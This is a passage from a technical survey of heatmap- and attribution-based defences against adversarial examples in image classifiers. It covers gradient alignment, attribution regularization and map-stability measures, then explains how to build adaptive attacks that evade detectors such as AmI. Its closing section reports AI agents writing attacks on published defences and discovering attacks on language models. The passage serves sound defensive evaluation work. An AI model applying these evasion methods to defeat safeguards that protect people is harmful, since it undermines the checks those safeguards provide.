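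The last column of the table fits this explanation. The loss gradient depends on differences between class gradients, so a shared edge pattern would mostly cancel out. In the edge-trained network, the loss gradient matches the edges less well than the class gradient does, while the other two robust networks show no such gap. Measuring the size of the differences between class gradients would test the explanation, but the paper's tables of gradient size and curvature omit the edge-trained network.

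*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers another explanation, attributing aligned gradients to robustness against changes that lead off the data manifold. The manifold is the tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values that natural images occupy. Some small changes to an image, such as a slightly longer ear, produce another natural image, but most, such as speckled noise, lead off the manifold. If noise barely affects a network's output, most of the network's gradient must lie along natural changes, so the gradient looks like part of a picture.

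On this account, alignment is a consequence of robustness to noise-like changes, so an aligned network may still be vulnerable to natural ones. Suppose a network's lead is $10(u - 0.9)$, where $u$ measures a natural feature, such as the length of an ear. At $u = 1$, the gradient points entirely along a natural direction, so it is perfectly aligned, but lowering $u$ by just over 0.1 flips the prediction. Ordinary attacks mostly look like noise, so resistance to noise-like changes would still help against them. That could explain why enforcing alignment gives partial robustness.

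None of these experiments changed the alignment while holding the gradient's size fixed, so they cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The evidence favours size as the more useful target, because penalising it in the same kind of network also produced image-like gradients and gave much higher robust accuracy than direct alignment.

### When stable attributions guarantee stable predictions

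The second idea is to train for attributions that do not change much under attack. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this in *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), using integrated gradients of the loss. Normally the path for integrated gradients runs from a neutral baseline to the image. Here the relevant part of the path runs from the clean image $x$ to a nearby image $x'$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x \to x') = (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L\big(x + a(x' - x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da .$$

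If a path first goes from the baseline to $x$ and then continues to $x'$, this last stretch is exactly what the change to the image adds to each pixel's attribution. By completeness, the attributions along it add up to the change in the loss:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x \to x') = L(x') - L(x) .$$

The method trains the network to minimise

$$L(x) + \lambda \max_{x'}\, s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x \to x')\big),$$

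where $x'$ ranges over all images within the budget and $s$ measures the size of the attributions. Let $s$ be their plain sum and set $\lambda = 1$. The objective becomes

$$L(x) + \max_{x'}\big[L(x') - L(x)\big] = \max_{x'} L(x'),$$

which is adversarial training. This version does not bring any new robustness, because it is the same method in different notation.

Summing the absolute values instead gives a stricter penalty. Suppose an attack changes two pixels, with attributions of $+2.0$ and $-1.9$. The loss rises by only 0.1, so adversarial training has little to correct. The absolute values add to 3.9, so the stricter penalty still pushes the network to rely less on both pixels. As with the bounds on heatmaps in earlier sections, the sum of absolute values can never be smaller than the change in the loss.

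If that sum is small for every image within the budget, the loss is also stable throughout the budget, so in this sense stable attributions do make predictions stable. The guarantee holds only for attributions of the loss on their original scale. Rescaling a map or comparing only its shape removes the guarantee, as in the earlier 2 × 2 example. Training also covers only the training images and the changes that its search finds.

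The two versions differ very little for small budgets, because each pixel's attribution is then roughly its change times its gradient, and both versions approach the gradient-size penalty from the previous section. They diverge only when the loss curves enough within the budget for attributions to grow and cancel each other out.

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2020) derived an upper limit on how far an attribution map can change, based on how closely the map aligns with the image. Their method, ART, trains networks to lower that limit. They mainly aimed for attributional robustness, which means keeping the explanation similar while the predicted label stays the same.

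### Stable maps on fragile networks

Attributional robustness does not imply robust accuracy, because it covers only altered images whose predicted label stays the same. A network that misclassifies every image under attack can still have perfect attributional robustness.

A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image, so its gradient heatmap never changes, but its predictions can be easy to flip. Suppose it has one weight of $+1$ or $-1$ for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and its score for an image is 5. An attacker can flip the prediction by changing every value by a little over 0.0016, less than half a grey level.

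*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* gives a formula that explains this. For a model with one layer, $f(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$, the change in the gradient map satisfies

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \ \le\ \sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\| .$$

As in the attacks on heatmaps described earlier, the curvature $H''$ determines how much the map changes, and the slope $H'$ determines how much the score changes. A linear $H$ has no curvature, so its map stays fixed even when a steep slope lets the score change a lot.

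*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* measures how stable maps are under attack. It scales the gradient maps of the original and altered images to length 1 and searches for the image change that moves the two maps furthest apart, with a very small penalty for changing the predicted probabilities. A sensitivity of 0 means the map's direction did not change. The table gives averages for a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

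| Training | Clean accuracy | Map sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Gradient-size penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, with ReLU replaced afterwards | 10% | 0.00 |

An average sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the two maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The last row comes from replacing the ReLUs in the trained network with a smoother function. This made the maps almost perfectly stable but reduced accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes. The paper uses this case to warn against relying on map stability alone.

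Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 made the maps far more stable with almost no drawback. Gradient descent with large steps cannot settle where the loss curves sharply in the weights, because each step would overshoot. In a simplified setting, the total curvature at a stable solution is at most $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first layer multiplies the image by its weights, so a small change to those weights can have the same effect as a small change to the image. If the loss changes little under one, it should therefore tend to change little under the other. The proof needs further assumptions and holds only on average.

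The experiments do not show that a higher learning rate makes predictions robust, because they measured accuracy only on clean images. The comparison with adversarial training is also weaker than it looks, because the attacks used to train the ResNet-50 had a budget of only 0.0001. Even if that refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, it is about a fortieth of a grey level, far below the 4/255 that ImageNet defences normally train for. A network trained on such small changes may have little robustness in either its predictions or its attributions.

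Stability also depends on the type of map. In a vision transformer trained on the same pictures, a higher learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the gradient map from 0.11 to 0.07. But it raised the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, from 0.12 to 0.35.

The difference comes from the softmax, which makes each query's attention weights add up to 1. If the weights are nearly equal and have to stay that way, an attack can hardly move them. Larger learning rates let the weights concentrate on fewer parts of the picture, which leaves more room for them to shift. An attention map that always spread its weight evenly would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing. When the softmax was replaced with a function that does not fix the total, the higher learning rate made some attention maps more stable, including rollout, where sensitivity fell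 from 0.29 to 0.17, but it made another kind of map less stable.

### Robust networks with less stable maps

The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block. The block sits after an early layer and works much like Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks, with a Gaussian blur as the averaging step.

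One of its stability measures, relative output stability, divides the relative change in a heatmap by the change in the class scores $z$:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x) - \phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\|z(x) - z(x')\|} .$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution map, and $x'$ must have the same predicted label as $x$. A lower value means a more stable map. The figures below are for plain gradient maps. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

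| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 2.54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 11.77 |

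On both datasets, adversarial training raised robust accuracy by about 50 points or more but worsened relative output stability. Smoothing recovered more than half of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10, and it slightly lowered robust accuracy on both. The robust accuracies come from PGD alone. The undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 4.8% accuracy under PGD, whereas AutoAttack usually reduces such networks to 0%, so the figures are best used for comparing the rows.

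The worse stability may be partly an effect of the formula, which divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes the scores change less, which raises the ratio. For example, if a small alteration changes an ordinary network's map by 40% and its scores by 2, the ratio is 0.2. If the same alteration changes a robust network's map by only 10% and its scores by 0.25, the ratio is 0.4. The robust network would be rated twice as unstable even though its map changed only a quarter as much.

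A measure that compares the maps directly, rather than relative to the class scores, gave the opposite result. When random noise changed the image but not the label, the maps of adversarially trained networks stayed more similar than those of ordinary networks, and smoothing increased the similarity further. Adversarial training can therefore make maps look more or less stable, depending on the measure.

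People can also prefer the heatmaps of a less robust network. In one study, 65 graduate students rated whether a heatmap gave enough information to understand the network's decision. Adversarially trained networks scored 2.99 out of 5, compared with 2.08 for ordinary networks. Smoothing raised the score to 3.33, and 58% of the participants found the smoothed networks' maps the easiest to understand. But the networks with smoothing were slightly less robust than those without it on both datasets in the study.

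## How should a heatmap-based defence be tested?

A network can have stable, image-like heatmaps and still be easy to fool, so the only way to judge a heatmap-based defence is to attack it. The attack also has to be designed for that defence. Pixel Deflection and CAFD looked strong against static attacks, but both failed almost completely against attacks that targeted the whole system.

Many other defences have also been broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then found that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference relied on gradient masking, and broke all seven.

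### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

Most researchers now run an adaptive attack on their own defence, but a weak adaptive attack can mislead as badly as a static one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, yet Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences using only known techniques, and found that most added no robustness. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

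*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found much the same in nine defences that adjust the image or the network for each input. None of the nine relies on heatmaps, but many heatmap-guided cleaners also adapt to each image. The table shows five of the nine defences on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | Retest | Same network without the defence | Computing time per image |
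|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural differential equation layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Image adjustment with a hand-written objective | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Image adjustment with a learned objective | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purifier based on an energy model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Self-supervised purifier | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

Four of the nine defences made an already robust network less robust. The energy-based purifier gave the largest real gain, but at 33.7% it was far behind adversarially trained networks. The last two columns are as informative as the retest because they show whether a defence improves the network it protects and how much computing time it needs.

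### Building the attack

An evaluator starts with code that takes an uncleaned image and returns the final answer. The code must include every part that runs at test time, such as the heatmap, mask, cleaner, classifier and any rule for rejecting images. If all of this is differentiable, as it is for CAFD, ordinary PGD on the whole system is an adaptive attack. If the defence uses heatmaps only in training, the system at test time is the trained network, so AutoAttack can target it directly.

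Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack of this kind and complicating it only if it fails, because a simple attack is easier to debug. They also suggest looking for a single component whose failure would make the whole defence fail. The channel-reweighting method CAS had such a component, since attacking only its early prediction did more damage than attacking its final one.

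A heatmap can block the gradient in two places. One is the mask, which many defences make with a hard threshold. Suppose a defence cleans every pixel whose map value $A$ exceeds 0.5, and one pixel has a value of 0.48. A slight increase would make the defence clean that pixel, but the threshold's derivative is zero there, so PGD gets no gradient through the mask. BPDA replaces that derivative with the slope of a smooth curve, such as the sigmoid $\sigma(20(A - 0.5))$, whose slope at 0.48 is about 4.8.

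The other obstacle is that Grad-CAM and input-gradient maps are computed from gradients, so an attacker needs second derivatives to change them. In a ReLU network, these derivatives are unreliable for the same reason that gradient penalties work badly. The attacker can compute them on a copy of the network with smooth activation functions and then check each result on the real network.

Any such substitute needs checking against the step it replaces. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, drops random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers attacked it with BPDA, assuming that the reconstruction stays close to the original image. Tramèr and colleagues found that this assumption was false for one of ME-Net's reconstruction methods.

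Against ME-Net, PGD with BPDA alone left an ordinary network with 35% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 50%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged each gradient over 40 random masks to account for the defence's randomness, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives the same architecture more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made the adversarially trained network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to find the most damaging changes.

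The attack has to do this averaging at every step. Another of the thirteen, Mixup Inference, blends each image with several random ones and averages the predictions. Its developers ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends within each step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the network without the defence.

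### Fooling the classifier and the heatmap together

Some defences reject an image if its heatmap looks abnormal. An attack on such a defence needs a wrong label and an innocent-looking map at the same time. One way to write this is

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\, L\big(F_r(x'),\, t\big) + \lambda\, d\big(A_r(x'),\, A^*\big) \Big].$$

- $F_r(x')$ is the output of the whole defended system, including any cleaning. The letter $r$ stands for the defence's random choices, and $\mathbb{E}_r$ averages over them.
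- $L(F_r(x'), t)$ is the classification loss for a wrong class $t$. It is low when the system returns that class. The attacker can try several classes and keep whichever works.
- $A_r(x')$ is the heatmap in exactly the form that the defence uses, drawn for the same class and rescaled in the same way.
- $A^*$ is the map that the attacker wants, usually the clean image's own map.
- $d$ is the defence's own measure of the distance between maps, and $\lambda$ sets how much the map counts relative to the label.

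Without the cleaning and the randomness, this is essentially the attack Zhang and colleagues used to change a network's label while barely changing its class activation map. An attack succeeds only if the final label is wrong *and* the defence accepts the image. The evaluator should try a range of values for $\lambda$, because if it is too small, the defence detects the change in the map, and if it is too large, the label does not change. A detector with a threshold $\tau$ requires only that $d$ stay below it, so replacing $d$ with $\max(0, d - \tau)$ lets the attack optimise only the label once the map is close enough.

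When the defence uses the heatmap only to choose where to clean, the attacker just needs a wrong label after cleaning, so the map term is unnecessary. The evaluator should start with $\lambda = 0$ and add the map term only if gradients through the mask prove useless.

The target map should also stay fixed during the attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a speech recognition detector that compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. If the attack pushes the partial transcript towards the full transcript as it changes, the two losses conflict. They instead pushed both transcripts towards the same fixed target phrase, and fooled the recogniser and the detector every time. The median change to the recording rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 values.

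A clean image's own map can be the wrong target if the detector has learned what maps normally look like for each class, since a dog's map may look odd under the label "truck". The attacker can then copy a real truck. Tramèr and colleagues did this to a detector that measures how much random noise changes an image's class scores. Ordinary attacks gave themselves away by making the network either unusually confident or unusually unsure. The new attack instead matched the class scores $z$ of a clean image $x_t$ from another class:

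$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the simplest version of the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images. Averaging the attack's loss over the noise reduced the detection rate to 0%.

An attacker facing a detector based on class activation maps could match the last convolutional features instead of the scores. In a network with average pooling, those features determine both the class scores and the maps, so a close enough match would reproduce both without needing $\lambda$.

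### The case of "Attacks Meet Interpretability"

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, presented AmI, a detector for adversarial examples in face recognition. They reasoned that a network should identify a person from features such as the eyes and nose, and that an adversarial example must be exploiting something else. AmI does not draw a heatmap over the picture. It scores the network's internal neurons instead, looking for those that respond to each facial feature:

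1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and record which neurons change more than the median for their layer.
2. Paste the original nose into photographs of other people, and record which neurons change no more than the median.
3. Call the neurons on both lists "witnesses" for the nose, and repeat for the eyes and mouth.
4. Make a copy of the network that amplifies the witnesses and weakens other strongly active neurons.
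5. Run both networks on each new image, and flag the image if they name different people.

The copy changes a witness's value $v$ to

$$v' = 1.15\,v + \Big(1 - e^{-(v - v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\Big)v ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values in that layer. The paper sets $\beta$ to 60. A witness five standard deviations above the minimum then grows by a factor of 1.23. With $\beta = 5$, it would grow by a factor of 1.78.

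Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial examples on average across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs. In the same tests, an earlier detector caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%. But the attacks, each tested on 100 images, were not designed to evade AmI.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) showed that AmI is not robust. Carlini picked a wrong identity at random and ran an ordinary attack on the original network until it assigned that identity very high confidence. He then checked whether AmI's second network gave the same identity, and if it didn't, he tried again with another. This worked for every image, with a median of 25 attempts, while changing no pixel value by more than 0.01 of the brightness range. AmI's detection rate was therefore 0%, lower than its false alarm rate.

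The two results are roughly compatible if every attempt has the same chance of success. A median of 25 attempts then implies a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would catch roughly 97% of single attempts, in line with what Tao and colleagues measured. Their test gave the attacker one try per image, but a white-box attacker can run the detector privately and submit only the image that gets through. Carlini did not use the detector's gradients, and expected that an attack that did would need far less work.

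Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, later defended the method in part. They could not reproduce the published detection rates with $\beta = 60$, measuring 19% instead of 97% for one patch attack. They matched the published figures only by choosing a different $\beta$ for different attacks, which a defender cannot do without knowing the attack in advance. They also repeated Carlini's attack and found that AmI with $\beta = 5$ caught all four examples that had evaded it at 60. However, they did not run a new attack against the retuned detector.

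In a follow-up, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, two of the three, Ma and Ye (2025), ran the retuned detector on 6,705 altered photographs. It flagged all 1,320 that fooled the original network, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network still classified correctly. The improvement came from flagging nearly every altered photograph, whether or not it fooled the network. Ma and Ye also found that detection rates varied with the operating system and the software framework. No published test shows AmI resisting an attack designed for it at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

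### Warning signs

Some results suggest that an attack was too weak even before anyone has built a stronger one. A common example is a PGD score far above the AutoAttack score, since a stable network should resist both attacks about equally well. TGA-ZSR's 11-point gap between the two deserved suspicion for this reason, although the scores came from different networks.

With cleaners, the absence of such a gap proves little. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack was not designed for defences that run an optimisation at test time. It can be the weaker of the two attacks, as it was against *Divide and Conquer*.

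An evaluator should count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, because two strong attacks can fool different images. Suppose one attack fools 40 of 100 images and another fools 45. If both attacks fool the same 38 images, together they fool 47, and robust accuracy is at most 53%. If they have only 10 in common, together they fool 75, and robust accuracy is at most 25%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses a similar principle to rank attacks, scoring each by how close it comes to the best combined result of all the attacks.

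The disagreement can also expose a fault in the test. The original evaluation of the neural differential equation layer used AutoAttack images made on the network without the layer and transferred to the full system. But AutoAttack returns the clean image whenever it fails, and this network was already robust, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy under this test. When they transferred images from a version of PGD that altered every picture, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

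A query-based attack should not beat a gradient-based one, because the gradient gives the attacker extra information. If the query-based attack does better, the gradient is probably misleading. The defence with a hand-written objective had an accuracy of 79.2% in its own paper. Croce and colleagues reduced this to 66.6% with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. The network without the defence had the same accuracy, 66.6%.

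Tramèr and colleagues attacked an extreme case, a defence called k-WTA that replaces ReLU with a deliberately discontinuous function. The loss jumps when the image changes by less than 0.1%, so the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. They instead used the average slope around the image, estimated from 20,000 random perturbations, and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

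A query-based attack that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, especially against a random defence, where the outputs the attack relies on keep changing. Transferred attacks are also a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

Accuracy that stays above zero at an unlimited budget shows that the attack is broken, as it was for the ballot-reading network. A limited budget can reveal the same problem. On handwritten digits, a budget of half the brightness range lets an attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey, so a classifier cannot score much above 10% on ten equally common classes. With an unlimited budget, a heatmap detector's detection rate should also fall to its false-alarm rate, because the attacker can swap in a real photograph of a truck, which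 has an ordinary truck's heatmap.

### Replacing the heatmap with a random one

A defence can pass all these tests even if its heatmap contributes nothing. The gain may come from added noise, extra computation or averaging several predictions. To check, the evaluator can replace the heatmap with one unrelated to the image and repeat the adaptive attack. If robust accuracy stays the same, the heatmap did not cause the gain, though the gain may still be real.

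The closest published tests remove the map instead of randomising it. Prakash et al. and Kou et al. compared Pixel Deflection with and without its map, and Lin et al. did the same for the mask in *Divide and Conquer*. Removing the map can also change the amount of cleaning, since Pixel Deflection swaps more pixels without it. Lin et al. addressed this by examining the overall noise level separately.

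A heatmap borrowed from another image is a better control. It has realistic hot and cold areas, so the defence does about the same amount of cleaning, but in the wrong places. The equivalent control for a training penalty compares the network's maps with mismatched or shuffled targets. The penalty's weight needs retuning for each version, because a penalty too weak to affect training will make every kind of map look equally good.

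AmI shows why a control with randomly chosen neurons is needed even after a careful ablation. Tao and colleagues tested their method without the witnesses, the neurons it links to facial features, for one feature at a time. Leaving out those for the nose hardly affected detection but raised false alarms from 9.91% to 27.41%. The choice of neurons therefore seems to affect how often ordinary photographs are flagged. Whether it also helps to catch attacks is less clear, since any large enough disturbance to the network might make the two predictions disagree. Tao and colleagues could have tested this by comparing their witnesses with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons at the same rate of false alarms, but they did not try random neurons.

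### Can AI agents run the tests?

Building a separate attack for every defence takes expert time. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automated part of this work with a program that searches combinations of known attack components, although Tramèr and colleagues had argued in 2020 that the work could not be automated. In tests on 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten and did about as well or slightly better on the rest.

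Language models can also read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this on 51 implementations from published research and 24 simplified versions written for a training course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and breaks a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half its value on clean images. In the paper's July 2025 version, Claude Opus 4, the best single model on the research code, broke 30% of those defences and 79% of the simplified ones. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%, respectively.

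In an earlier test, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable and broke 11. It never found a way around gradient masking. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have. A defence may therefore survive such a test only because its code would not run.

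These scores come from mid-2025 models. AI agents have become much more capable since, so current ones would probably break a larger share of the defences. Even the early agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents discovered better algorithms for attacking language models than the published ones, and proposes that every new defence should have to withstand attacks developed this way.
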